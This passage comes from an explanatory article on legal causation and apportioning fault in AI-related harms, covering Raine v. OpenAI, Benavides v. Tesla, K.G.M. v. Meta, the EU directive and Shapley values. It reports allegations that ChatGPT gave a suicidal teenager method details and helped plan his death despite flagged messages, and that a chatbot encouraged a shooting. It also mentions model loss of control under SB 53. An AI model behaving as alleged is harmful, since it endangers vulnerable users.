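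| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor would have caught it | 4 | 6 |
| Doctor would have missed it | 2 | 8 |

Compared with a doctor reading alone, the AI is a but-for cause of the ten misses in the top row. For six of those patients, however, the defect is not a but-for cause, because the software would have missed their tumours even after careful testing. They would have been better off if the clinic had never used the AI, but they can't win a claim against the developer for poor testing. For the two patients at the bottom left, the defect is a but-for cause but the use of AI is not, because a doctor alone would also have missed their tumours, while a careful developer's software would have found them.

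A claim against the clinic needs a different comparison, with what would have happened at a careful clinic. If a careful clinic would have had the doctor read every scan as well, all ten tumours in the top row would have been caught without the clinic's breach. Four patients can blame both the clinic and the developer, since either could have prevented the miss. Six can blame only the clinic, two can blame only the developer, and eight can blame neither.

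Patients also have to prove which group they belong to, and the usual standard in a civil case is "more likely than not". If the table is the only evidence, the chance that the defect harmed any given patient is 6 in 20, or 30%. All 20 claims against the developer would therefore fail, including those of the six people its carelessness harmed. If a tested version would have spotted 11 of the tumours, the chance would be 55%, and all 20 claims might succeed.

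Some US states soften this rule in medical cases by letting patients claim for a lost chance. Washington's Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), where a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. If the clinic has kept the scan, an expert may be able to test causation more directly by running a corrected version of the AI on it and checking whether it finds the tumour. The expert can't retest the doctor this way, because the doctor now knows that the patient had cancer.

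### Describing careful conduct

Before a court can ask what would have happened without a breach, someone has to describe what careful conduct would have been. For claims about a product's design, many US courts ask for a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. That design then becomes the reference state. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

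It is still unclear how far product law covers chatbots. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court accepted at an early stage that a mass-marketed chatbot app could be a product, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). That case concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot.

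The wording of the breach can decide a case. If a patient accuses the clinic's developer of failing to test, the patient has to show that tests would have revealed the fault, that the developer would have fixed it, and that the fix would have caught this tumour. If each step has a 75% chance given the one before, the chance of all three is only 42%. If the patient instead accuses the developer of releasing software that fails on older scanners, the patient has to show only the last step, which has a 75% chance.

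Claims about missing warnings depend on whether anyone would have read the warning and acted on it. If a clinic never opened the developer's safety notices, a missing notice made no difference. Many US courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, so the defendant has to prove otherwise.

Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the problem of AI agents that might harm outsiders even when everyone takes reasonable care. In a negligence case, there would then be no breach to remove from the comparison, and the victim would get nothing even if the agent had obviously caused the harm. US law already treats a few activities, such as blasting, differently. Someone who sets off explosives must pay for the damage even if they were careful, so courts compare what happened with what would have happened without the blast.

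### Harms with more than one sufficient cause

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes US law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 26 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm sets out the but-for test, under which conduct is a factual cause "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct".

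Section 27 deals with overdetermination. Suppose the clinic operates whenever either reader reports a tumour. The doctor carelessly reports a tumour in a healthy patient, and the AI does the same because its developer was careless. Either report alone would have led to the operation, so neither is a but-for cause. Both are factual causes under section 27 and under Wright's NESS test, even if one of the reports was an innocent mistake.

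The Restatement extends the rule to groups. In its example, three people each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two of them leaning would have moved the car, but one alone would not. All three are factual causes. The rule does not cover preemption. If the surgeon had already operated because of the doctor's alarm, the AI's later alarm did not cause the operation.

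In older cases, courts often asked more loosely whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Third Restatement dropped this test because juries could read it as either stricter or weaker than the but-for test, but California kept it. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the state's Supreme Court decided that the traditional instruction on "proximate cause" could mislead juries. Under the current standard instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Judges normally add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The two tests therefore give the same answer in most California cases, and they differ mainly when there are several causes, each sufficient to produce the harm.

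The US Supreme Court took a strict view of causation in a criminal case, *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold heroin to a man who took it with several other drugs and died. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" use of the drug. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but they could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough and that prosecutors have to prove the drug was a but-for cause, at least where it would not have been fatal by itself.

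In *Burrage*, Justice Antonin Scalia explained the ordinary meaning of "results from" with a baseball game. If a team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory results from that home run. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say that the victory resulted from a home run in the first inning. A but-for cause need not act alone, however. Poison given to a man weakened by disease is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it. Scalia also relied on the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, so the decision does not settle what similar words mean in a civil claim.

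### When nobody knows which defendant did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one pellet hit him in the eye. Each had at most an even chance of having fired it, so he could not have won against either under the usual standard. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired the pellet. Neither could, so both were liable. The Third Restatement adopts this rule where the claimant sues everyone who might have caused the harm, shows that all of them acted wrongfully, and can't reasonably be expected to identify who caused it.

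In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell could not find out which had made her mother's. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

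A clinic that used two defective AI systems and lost its records might be able to use the rule from *Summers*. *Sindell* fits AI less well because it relied on all the companies having made the drug to the same formula. A developer with a large market share may sell a safer system than a small rival, and dividing liability by sales would make it liable for the rival's defects. AI systems also usually keep logs, so it should be easier to identify the system that was used than a drug taken decades earlier.

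### Coincidences and other people's choices

A breach can be a but-for cause and still not lead to liability. Suppose a careless software error delays a patient's results by ten minutes, and a car hits the patient on the way home. Without the delay, the patient would have crossed the road before the car arrived. But slow software doesn't generally make road accidents more likely, so the developer is not liable.

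The Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old, who drops it on her toe, breaking the toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might have shot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

Courts use the same approach when another person's act comes between the breach and the harm. If that act was among the dangers that made the conduct careless, the original wrongdoer can still be liable. In one such dispute, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented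 the attack.

Causation is harder to establish when the harm is a suicide. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which broke the causal link to anyone else's carelessness. They made exceptions where the defendant had caused an uncontrollable suicidal impulse or had a duty to protect the person, as a hospital or prison does. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to hold pastors liable for failing to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. A chatbot's developer might compare itself to the pastors, but the comparison is weaker if the chatbot also encouraged the suicide, as several families allege.

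An AI system's own behaviour could also seem to be an intervening act. From January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm.

### What the parties allege in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. No jury has yet tested either side's allegations about why he died.

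The *Complaint* (2025) filed by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, says that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The parents allege that it gave him detailed information about methods of suicide, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. They argue that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

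In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT originally had to refuse any discussion of self-harm. They say OpenAI replaced this rule in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation, then removed suicide from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. They argue that a reasonable company would have kept the earlier rule, or built in automatic shutdowns and referrals to real help. The comparison is therefore between what happened and what would have happened if Adam had used a version of ChatGPT that ended these conversations. In the language of Californian law, they call OpenAI's breach "a substantial factor" in his death.

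OpenAI denies this, alleging in a court filing that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, Claims Journal, 2025). It points to chats in which he described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and in which he said that people he had asked for help had ignored him. It also alleges that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also blames misuse, saying that Adam lacked parental consent and allegedly got around the safeguards (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

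Even if Adam had been at risk for years, the breach could still have caused his death. Like the sick man who is poisoned, he might have lived without it. But his history would make it more likely that he would have died anyway, and the parents have to show that he probably would have lived.

How much the 100 referrals matter depends on the alternative design. If a careful company would only have referred Adam to help more often, the referrals suggest that this would have changed little. If the company would have ended the conversations, the referrals are much weaker evidence, because ChatGPT allegedly kept talking to him about suicide after making them. The parents' case seems stronger if they focus on the refusal rule.

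But there may be no direct evidence of how Adam would have reacted to that rule. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after OpenAI allegedly replaced it. The parents point out that his use grew after the February 2025 change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages about self-harm increased tenfold. This fits their theory, but worsening mental health could also explain both increases. Comparing similar users before and after each change would provide better evidence, though it would still be about a group rather than Adam himself.

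Experts could also rerun Adam's conversations with the earlier rule in place. That could show how ChatGPT would have answered, but not what Adam would have done next. He might have talked to someone he knew, or used a search engine or a rival chatbot. The parents face a similar problem with their claim about warnings, since they have to show that a warning would have led them to monitor or stop his use in time.

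The parents have a better answer to the argument that suicide was Adam's own act. They argue that OpenAI removed a safeguard meant for people at risk of suicide. If it did, his death is the kind of harm that made the removal careless. If OpenAI's software did flag 377 messages, it would also be hard to call this use of ChatGPT unforeseeable.

The court has not yet reached these questions. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court joined *Raine* to 11 other cases against OpenAI, although Adam's parents opposed this, and paused all of them until a trial judge took over (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents families, announced three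 more lawsuits, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### When European courts presume the missing link

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes some of these gaps easier for injured people to fill. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law, and it covers software, including AI. Injured people don't have to prove carelessness. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but courts must presume some of these in certain situations:

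- **Defect:** the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Causal link:** the claimant has proved the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- **Defect, causal link or both:** proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

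The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the directive's preamble, claimants can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how an AI system works.

Suppose the directive covered the clinic's AI, and the 20 patients proved that it had a defect in reading images from older scanners. A missed tumour on such an image is typical of that defect, so a court would probably presume the causal link for all 20. The developer could then run a corrected version on each scan. The corrected version would still miss 14 of the tumours, which would rebut the presumption for those patients, and the other six would win. All 20 would have lost under the ordinary standard of proof if the group figures were their only evidence. The outcome improves because the burden falls on the company that can rerun the software, although a court would need to check that the rerun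 was faithful.

The presumption for excessively difficult cases is less predictable because the directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. One national court might accept a 40% chance, while another might require more than half. The directive is clearer that if a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage, the manufacturer can't use that conduct to reduce what it owes the injured person.

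But the directive covers manufacturers and others who supply products, not a clinic that uses an AI carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Under the proposal, courts would have presumed that a fault caused the AI's output if the claimant proved a relevant fault and showed that it had probably influenced the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who sue the clinic will therefore have to rely on national rules about proof.

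### Causal words in California's frontier-AI law

Laws about the most powerful AI systems also use causal language, mainly to decide what developers must assess and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain model behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

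The law doesn't define "materially contribute". Suppose an attack had a 70% chance of success with the model and would have had a 60% chance without it. If the attack succeeds, and the model never reduces an attacker's chances, the probability that the attack would have failed without the model is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. A court that required a but-for cause would probably find no contribution, but one that asked only whether the model had significantly raised the risk might find one. The phrase also leaves open whether to compare the outcome with what would have happened with no model, as in this calculation, or with a model that had better safeguards, as in a negligence case.

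SB 53 specifies a comparison for information. A model's output doesn't count if people could get substantially similar information from a public source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). Excluding foundation models as sources keeps the baseline from changing as search engines add AI. But the exception covers only information, so it gives no baseline for a model that carries out an attack itself.

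Developers must also report critical safety incidents, whose definitions use other causal words. One covers theft of model weights that "results in" death or injury, and another covers a loss of control "causing" either. *Burrage* supports reading "results in" as a but-for test, but that case concerned a federal criminal law and does not bind California courts interpreting this statute.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a more specific test for harm done by a person using a model. The harm would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53. SB 53 has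 no such test, so developers have to judge for themselves how much help from a model amounts to a material contribution.

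## How courts divide responsibility into shares

Proving that two defendants caused the same harm doesn't settle how much each owes. For each of the four clinic patients who can blame both the clinic and the developer, removing either breach would have prevented the whole harm, so causation alone can't justify assigning 70% of the responsibility to the clinic and 30% to the developer.

Some injuries can be divided by cause. If one driver breaks a cyclist's arm and another later breaks the cyclist's leg, each driver can pay for the injury they caused. For an indivisible injury, such as a death, juries in most US states instead assign percentages of responsibility, a system called comparative fault.

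The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportioning liability gives jurors two kinds of factors to weigh but no formula for combining them. One is the nature of each party's conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm.

The meaning of "strength" is unclear when both breaches were but-for causes. A juror might compare how much each breach raised the risk beforehand. The clinic's failure to have a doctor read every scan raised the number of missed tumours from 10 in 100 to 20. The developer's failure to test raised it from 14 to 20. The increases of 10 and 6 would give the clinic 62.5% of the responsibility and the developer 37.5%. But these figures describe the risk to all patients, and this patient would not have been harmed if either breach had been avoided.

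### When one party can't pay

Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, and the jury assigns 70% of the responsibility to the clinic and 30% to the developer. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so if the clinic is bankrupt, the patient gets $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which can then try to recover $700,000 from the clinic. This rule leaves the percentages unchanged but shifts the risk that the clinic can't pay from the patient to the developer.

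States often mix the two. In California, liability is generally joint for economic losses such as medical bills, and several for non-economic losses such as pain. If $600,000 of the patient's loss were economic, the developer might have to pay all of that plus 30% of the other $400,000, or $720,000 in total. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006, and that change made a large difference in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

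### The crash in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

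According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it didn't warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla over several features of the design:

- Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road.
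- In three months, McGee's inattention had led the car to lock him out of Autopilot 23 times. He could turn it back on by putting the car in park and then in drive.
- The emergency brakes did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's marketing had given drivers too much confidence. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, although he had probably watched online videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

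The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed in a car without Autopilot, since people also drop their phones in ordinary cars. This was a problem for the plaintiffs' case, because blocking Autopilot on that road would have left McGee driving without it. One expert still thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

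The two positions are consistent if McGee drove differently because he trusted the system. He testified that he had expected his car to stop for a parked one, but he also accepted that watching the road was his job. A driver who knows Autopilot is off may leave a dropped phone on the floor. On this account, McGee resembled the doctor at the clinic who trusts an inactive AI.

Tesla (2025) used a different comparison in a post-trial motion, arguing that McGee was the sole cause and that tests showed none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided the crash. The tests are relevant to whether the car was defective, because Florida judges a design by the state of the art when the car was made. They are weaker evidence on causation, which depends on what a better design would have done, even if no company was selling one.

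### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla's compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for a loss, followed from that percentage:

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

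McGee had settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant. Reuters (2025) reported that he would not pay his share of the award. Under full joint and several liability, Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million, less a credit for McGee's settlement.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, against Tesla alone. These made up 82% of the $242.57 million total, so the award against Tesla was large even though its share of responsibility was small.

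Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that McGee's share should have been much closer to 100%. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

### The arguments on appeal

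Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups supported the appeal in July 2026 with the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that carmakers will stop adding safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. They also point out that removing one defect could cause other crashes, which a court looking only at this crash would not see. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might brake for something that isn't there and be hit from behind.

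The dispute over punitive damages is partly about whether Florida's cap, generally three times compensatory damages, should be based on the full loss or on Tesla's 33% share. The $200 million award would be legal under a cap based on the full loss ($387 million) but not under one based on Tesla's share ($127.71 million). Tesla argues for using its share, and gives the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss. That defendant would owe $3,000 in compensation, but a cap based on the full loss would allow $900,000 in punitive damages.

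The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, goes further and argues against any punitive damages when someone else was mainly at fault and the manufacturer followed industry standards. If the cap has to apply, the foundation would base it on Tesla's share too. It also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to no more than the compensation, which would mean $42.57 million.

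Tesla's example is a good argument against basing the cap on the full loss, but basing it on Tesla's share has an odd result too. If McGee had been less careless and the jury had assigned Tesla 60%, the cap would have been about $232 million and the $200 million award would have been legal, even though Tesla's car and conduct would have been the same. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

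### If the driver had sued

The claimants in *Benavides* had done nothing wrong, so the jury had no reason to reduce their damages. But Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A driver who is 67% responsible would collect nothing in most states.

Suppose a driver has a loss of $10 million and sues the carmaker for negligence. States use four main rules:

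| Rule | Driver 10% at fault | Driver 50% at fault | Driver 67% at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any fault defeats the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver must be less than 50% at fault | $9 million | 0 | 0 |
| The driver must be no more than 50% at fault | $9 million | $5 million | 0 |
| Fault reduces the damages but never defeats the claim | $9 million | $5 million | $3.3 million |

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep the first rule, and California and New York use the last. Florida also used the last rule when McGee crashed, but moved to the third for lawsuits filed after March 2023. Under the third rule, raising the driver's share from 50% to 51% reduces the driver's award from $5 million to nothing. That is a large sum to depend on one percentage point, because when a crash has two but-for causes, there are no correct causal percentages for the jury to find.

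The driver's conduct has been central in earlier cases. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla. Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. His family's case settled just before trial. The *Special Verdict Form* prepared for it would have required jurors to divide fault among several parties, including Tesla and California's transport department, in percentages that added up to 100%. This is the same efficiency condition that the Shapley value satisfies, but jurors have no formula for setting the shares.

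### A 70/30 split between Meta and YouTube

In *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*, a California jury had to consider years of a person's life. A 20-year-old woman argued that using social media as a teenager had led to addiction, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts without end. In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It set her compensatory damages at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, or $2.1 million and $0.9 million. It also recommended $3 million in punitive damages.

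Meta objected that a teenager's mental health problems can't be traced to a single app. But under California's substantial-factor test, a company can be liable even if other things also contributed to the harm. The 70% is Meta's share of the responsibility divided between two companies, not the share of her problems that Meta caused. The two companies' percentages add up to 100%, with nothing assigned to her family, her school, any illness, or TikTok and Snap, which settled after she sued them.

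The 70/30 split does not show what share of her suffering Meta caused. Suppose her suffering measured 10 on an invented scale, and would have measured 6 if neither company had been careless. Their carelessness then added 4. If Meta were responsible for 70% of that, its part would be 2.8, or 28% of her suffering. If she would not have suffered at all without the companies' carelessness, Meta's part would be 70%. The jury could have given the same split in both cases. The difference should affect the total damages, since defendants owe compensation only for harm they caused, but nobody can tell from the $3 million figure how much suffering the jury excluded.

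In June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

### When thousands of people contribute

Courts have more trouble setting percentages when they can't list the people responsible. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered how much a man who had possessed two images of a child's sexual abuse owed the victim. She had lost almost $3.4 million in income and treatment costs, partly because she knew thousands of people were viewing such images of her. Her losses would probably have been the same without him, so he was not a but-for cause.

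The Court decided he still had to pay an amount reflecting his relative role in causing her losses. It suggested that judges consider how many other offenders courts had convicted or were likely to convict, how many more were probably never caught, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had shared them or helped to make them. The amount should be neither trivial nor the full $3.4 million. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that judges have no real way to calculate a figure from such factors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, also dissenting, would have made each offender liable for the full amount.

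If all the offenders had done the same thing, an equal division would be natural and would match their Shapley values. With 3,400 offenders, each would owe $1,000. With 6,800, each would owe $500 for the same conduct. Nobody knows the true number, so the formula would not have helped the judge much. In 2018 Congress avoided the problem of very small shares by setting a minimum of $3,000 for each offender. A court might face similar difficulties if thousands of people used AI tools to harass one person.

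### Could the percentages be Shapley values?

To test the *Benavides* split against the Shapley value, treat McGee's inattention and Tesla's defective design as the two participants. Removing either means replacing it with careful conduct. Assume that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash even with the defective design, and let *p* be the chance that a distracted McGee would have crashed with a safer one:

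| Order of joining | Inattention adds | Defect adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention, then defect | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Defect, then inattention | 1 | 0 |
| Average | $(1+p)/2$ | $(1-p)/2$ |

If a safer design would certainly have prevented the crash, *p* is 0 and each gets 50%. Tesla gets 33% if *p* is 0.34, meaning a safer design had a 66% chance of preventing the crash. So the jury's answer is a possible Shapley value.

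But there is no reason to think the jurors reached it that way. To find causation, they had to think that a safer design would more likely than not have prevented the crash, so *p* had to be below 0.5. Tesla's Shapley value would then lie between 25% and 50%, whatever its conduct. A jury can go outside that range, and might assign 10% to a company that made an understandable mistake and 80% to one that knowingly hid a danger, even if *p* was the same.

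The shares also depend on how the participants are listed. Suppose fixing any one of three things would have prevented the crash: McGee's inattention, the lack of a restriction on where Autopilot worked, or the weak check on his attention. Each then gets a third of the responsibility, so Tesla's total is 67% and McGee's is 33%, the reverse of the jury's split. Grouping Tesla's two defects, as Owen values do, brings the shares back to 50% each.

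If Autopilot made McGee complacent, his inattention was partly an effect of the design, so treating the inattention and the defect as separate is also artificial. As in the sepsis example, an analyst could assume that changing the car would also have changed how much attention McGee paid, which would move some of his share to Tesla.

The 70/30 split in *K.G.M.* fits even more possibilities. Let *a* be the share of the companies' joint harm that Meta's carelessness would have caused alone, and *b* the share that YouTube's would have caused alone. Meta's Shapley value is

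$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2},$$

which is 70% whenever *a* is larger than *b* by 0.4. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0, removing YouTube's carelessness would have prevented 60% of the harm. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, removing it would have prevented only 10%. Even if the jury had calculated Shapley values perfectly, the split alone would not reveal what would have happened without either company's carelessness.

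### Formal methods in court

Formal methods would make it easier to see why two sides disagree. In *Benavides*, Tesla could argue that *p* was close to 1, and the plaintiffs that it was close to 0. They would have to name the design they meant and explain how McGee would have behaved with it. Two juries that accepted the same figures and the same list of participants would also reach the same shares, whereas ordinary juries can hear the same evidence and choose very different percentages.

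The main difficulty is finding the figures. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to claim McGee would not have used his phone without Autopilot. A formula would turn such a guess into an exact percentage, which jurors might trust too much. The Shapley value also does not account for what each party knew or intended, unless the values assigned to the coalitions reflect it. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blame allows for beliefs, but a court would still have to decide whose beliefs to use.

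Experts would help jurors more by showing what would probably have happened without each breach, and then without any of them, with a range for each estimate. The jurors could use these estimates to judge the causal connection and then weigh the parties' conduct themselves. A Shapley value seems better suited to a dispute between two companies whose software failed together. The companies can often rerun the software with either fault corrected, and they can agree in their contract on who counts as a participant before either knows which choice will favour it.
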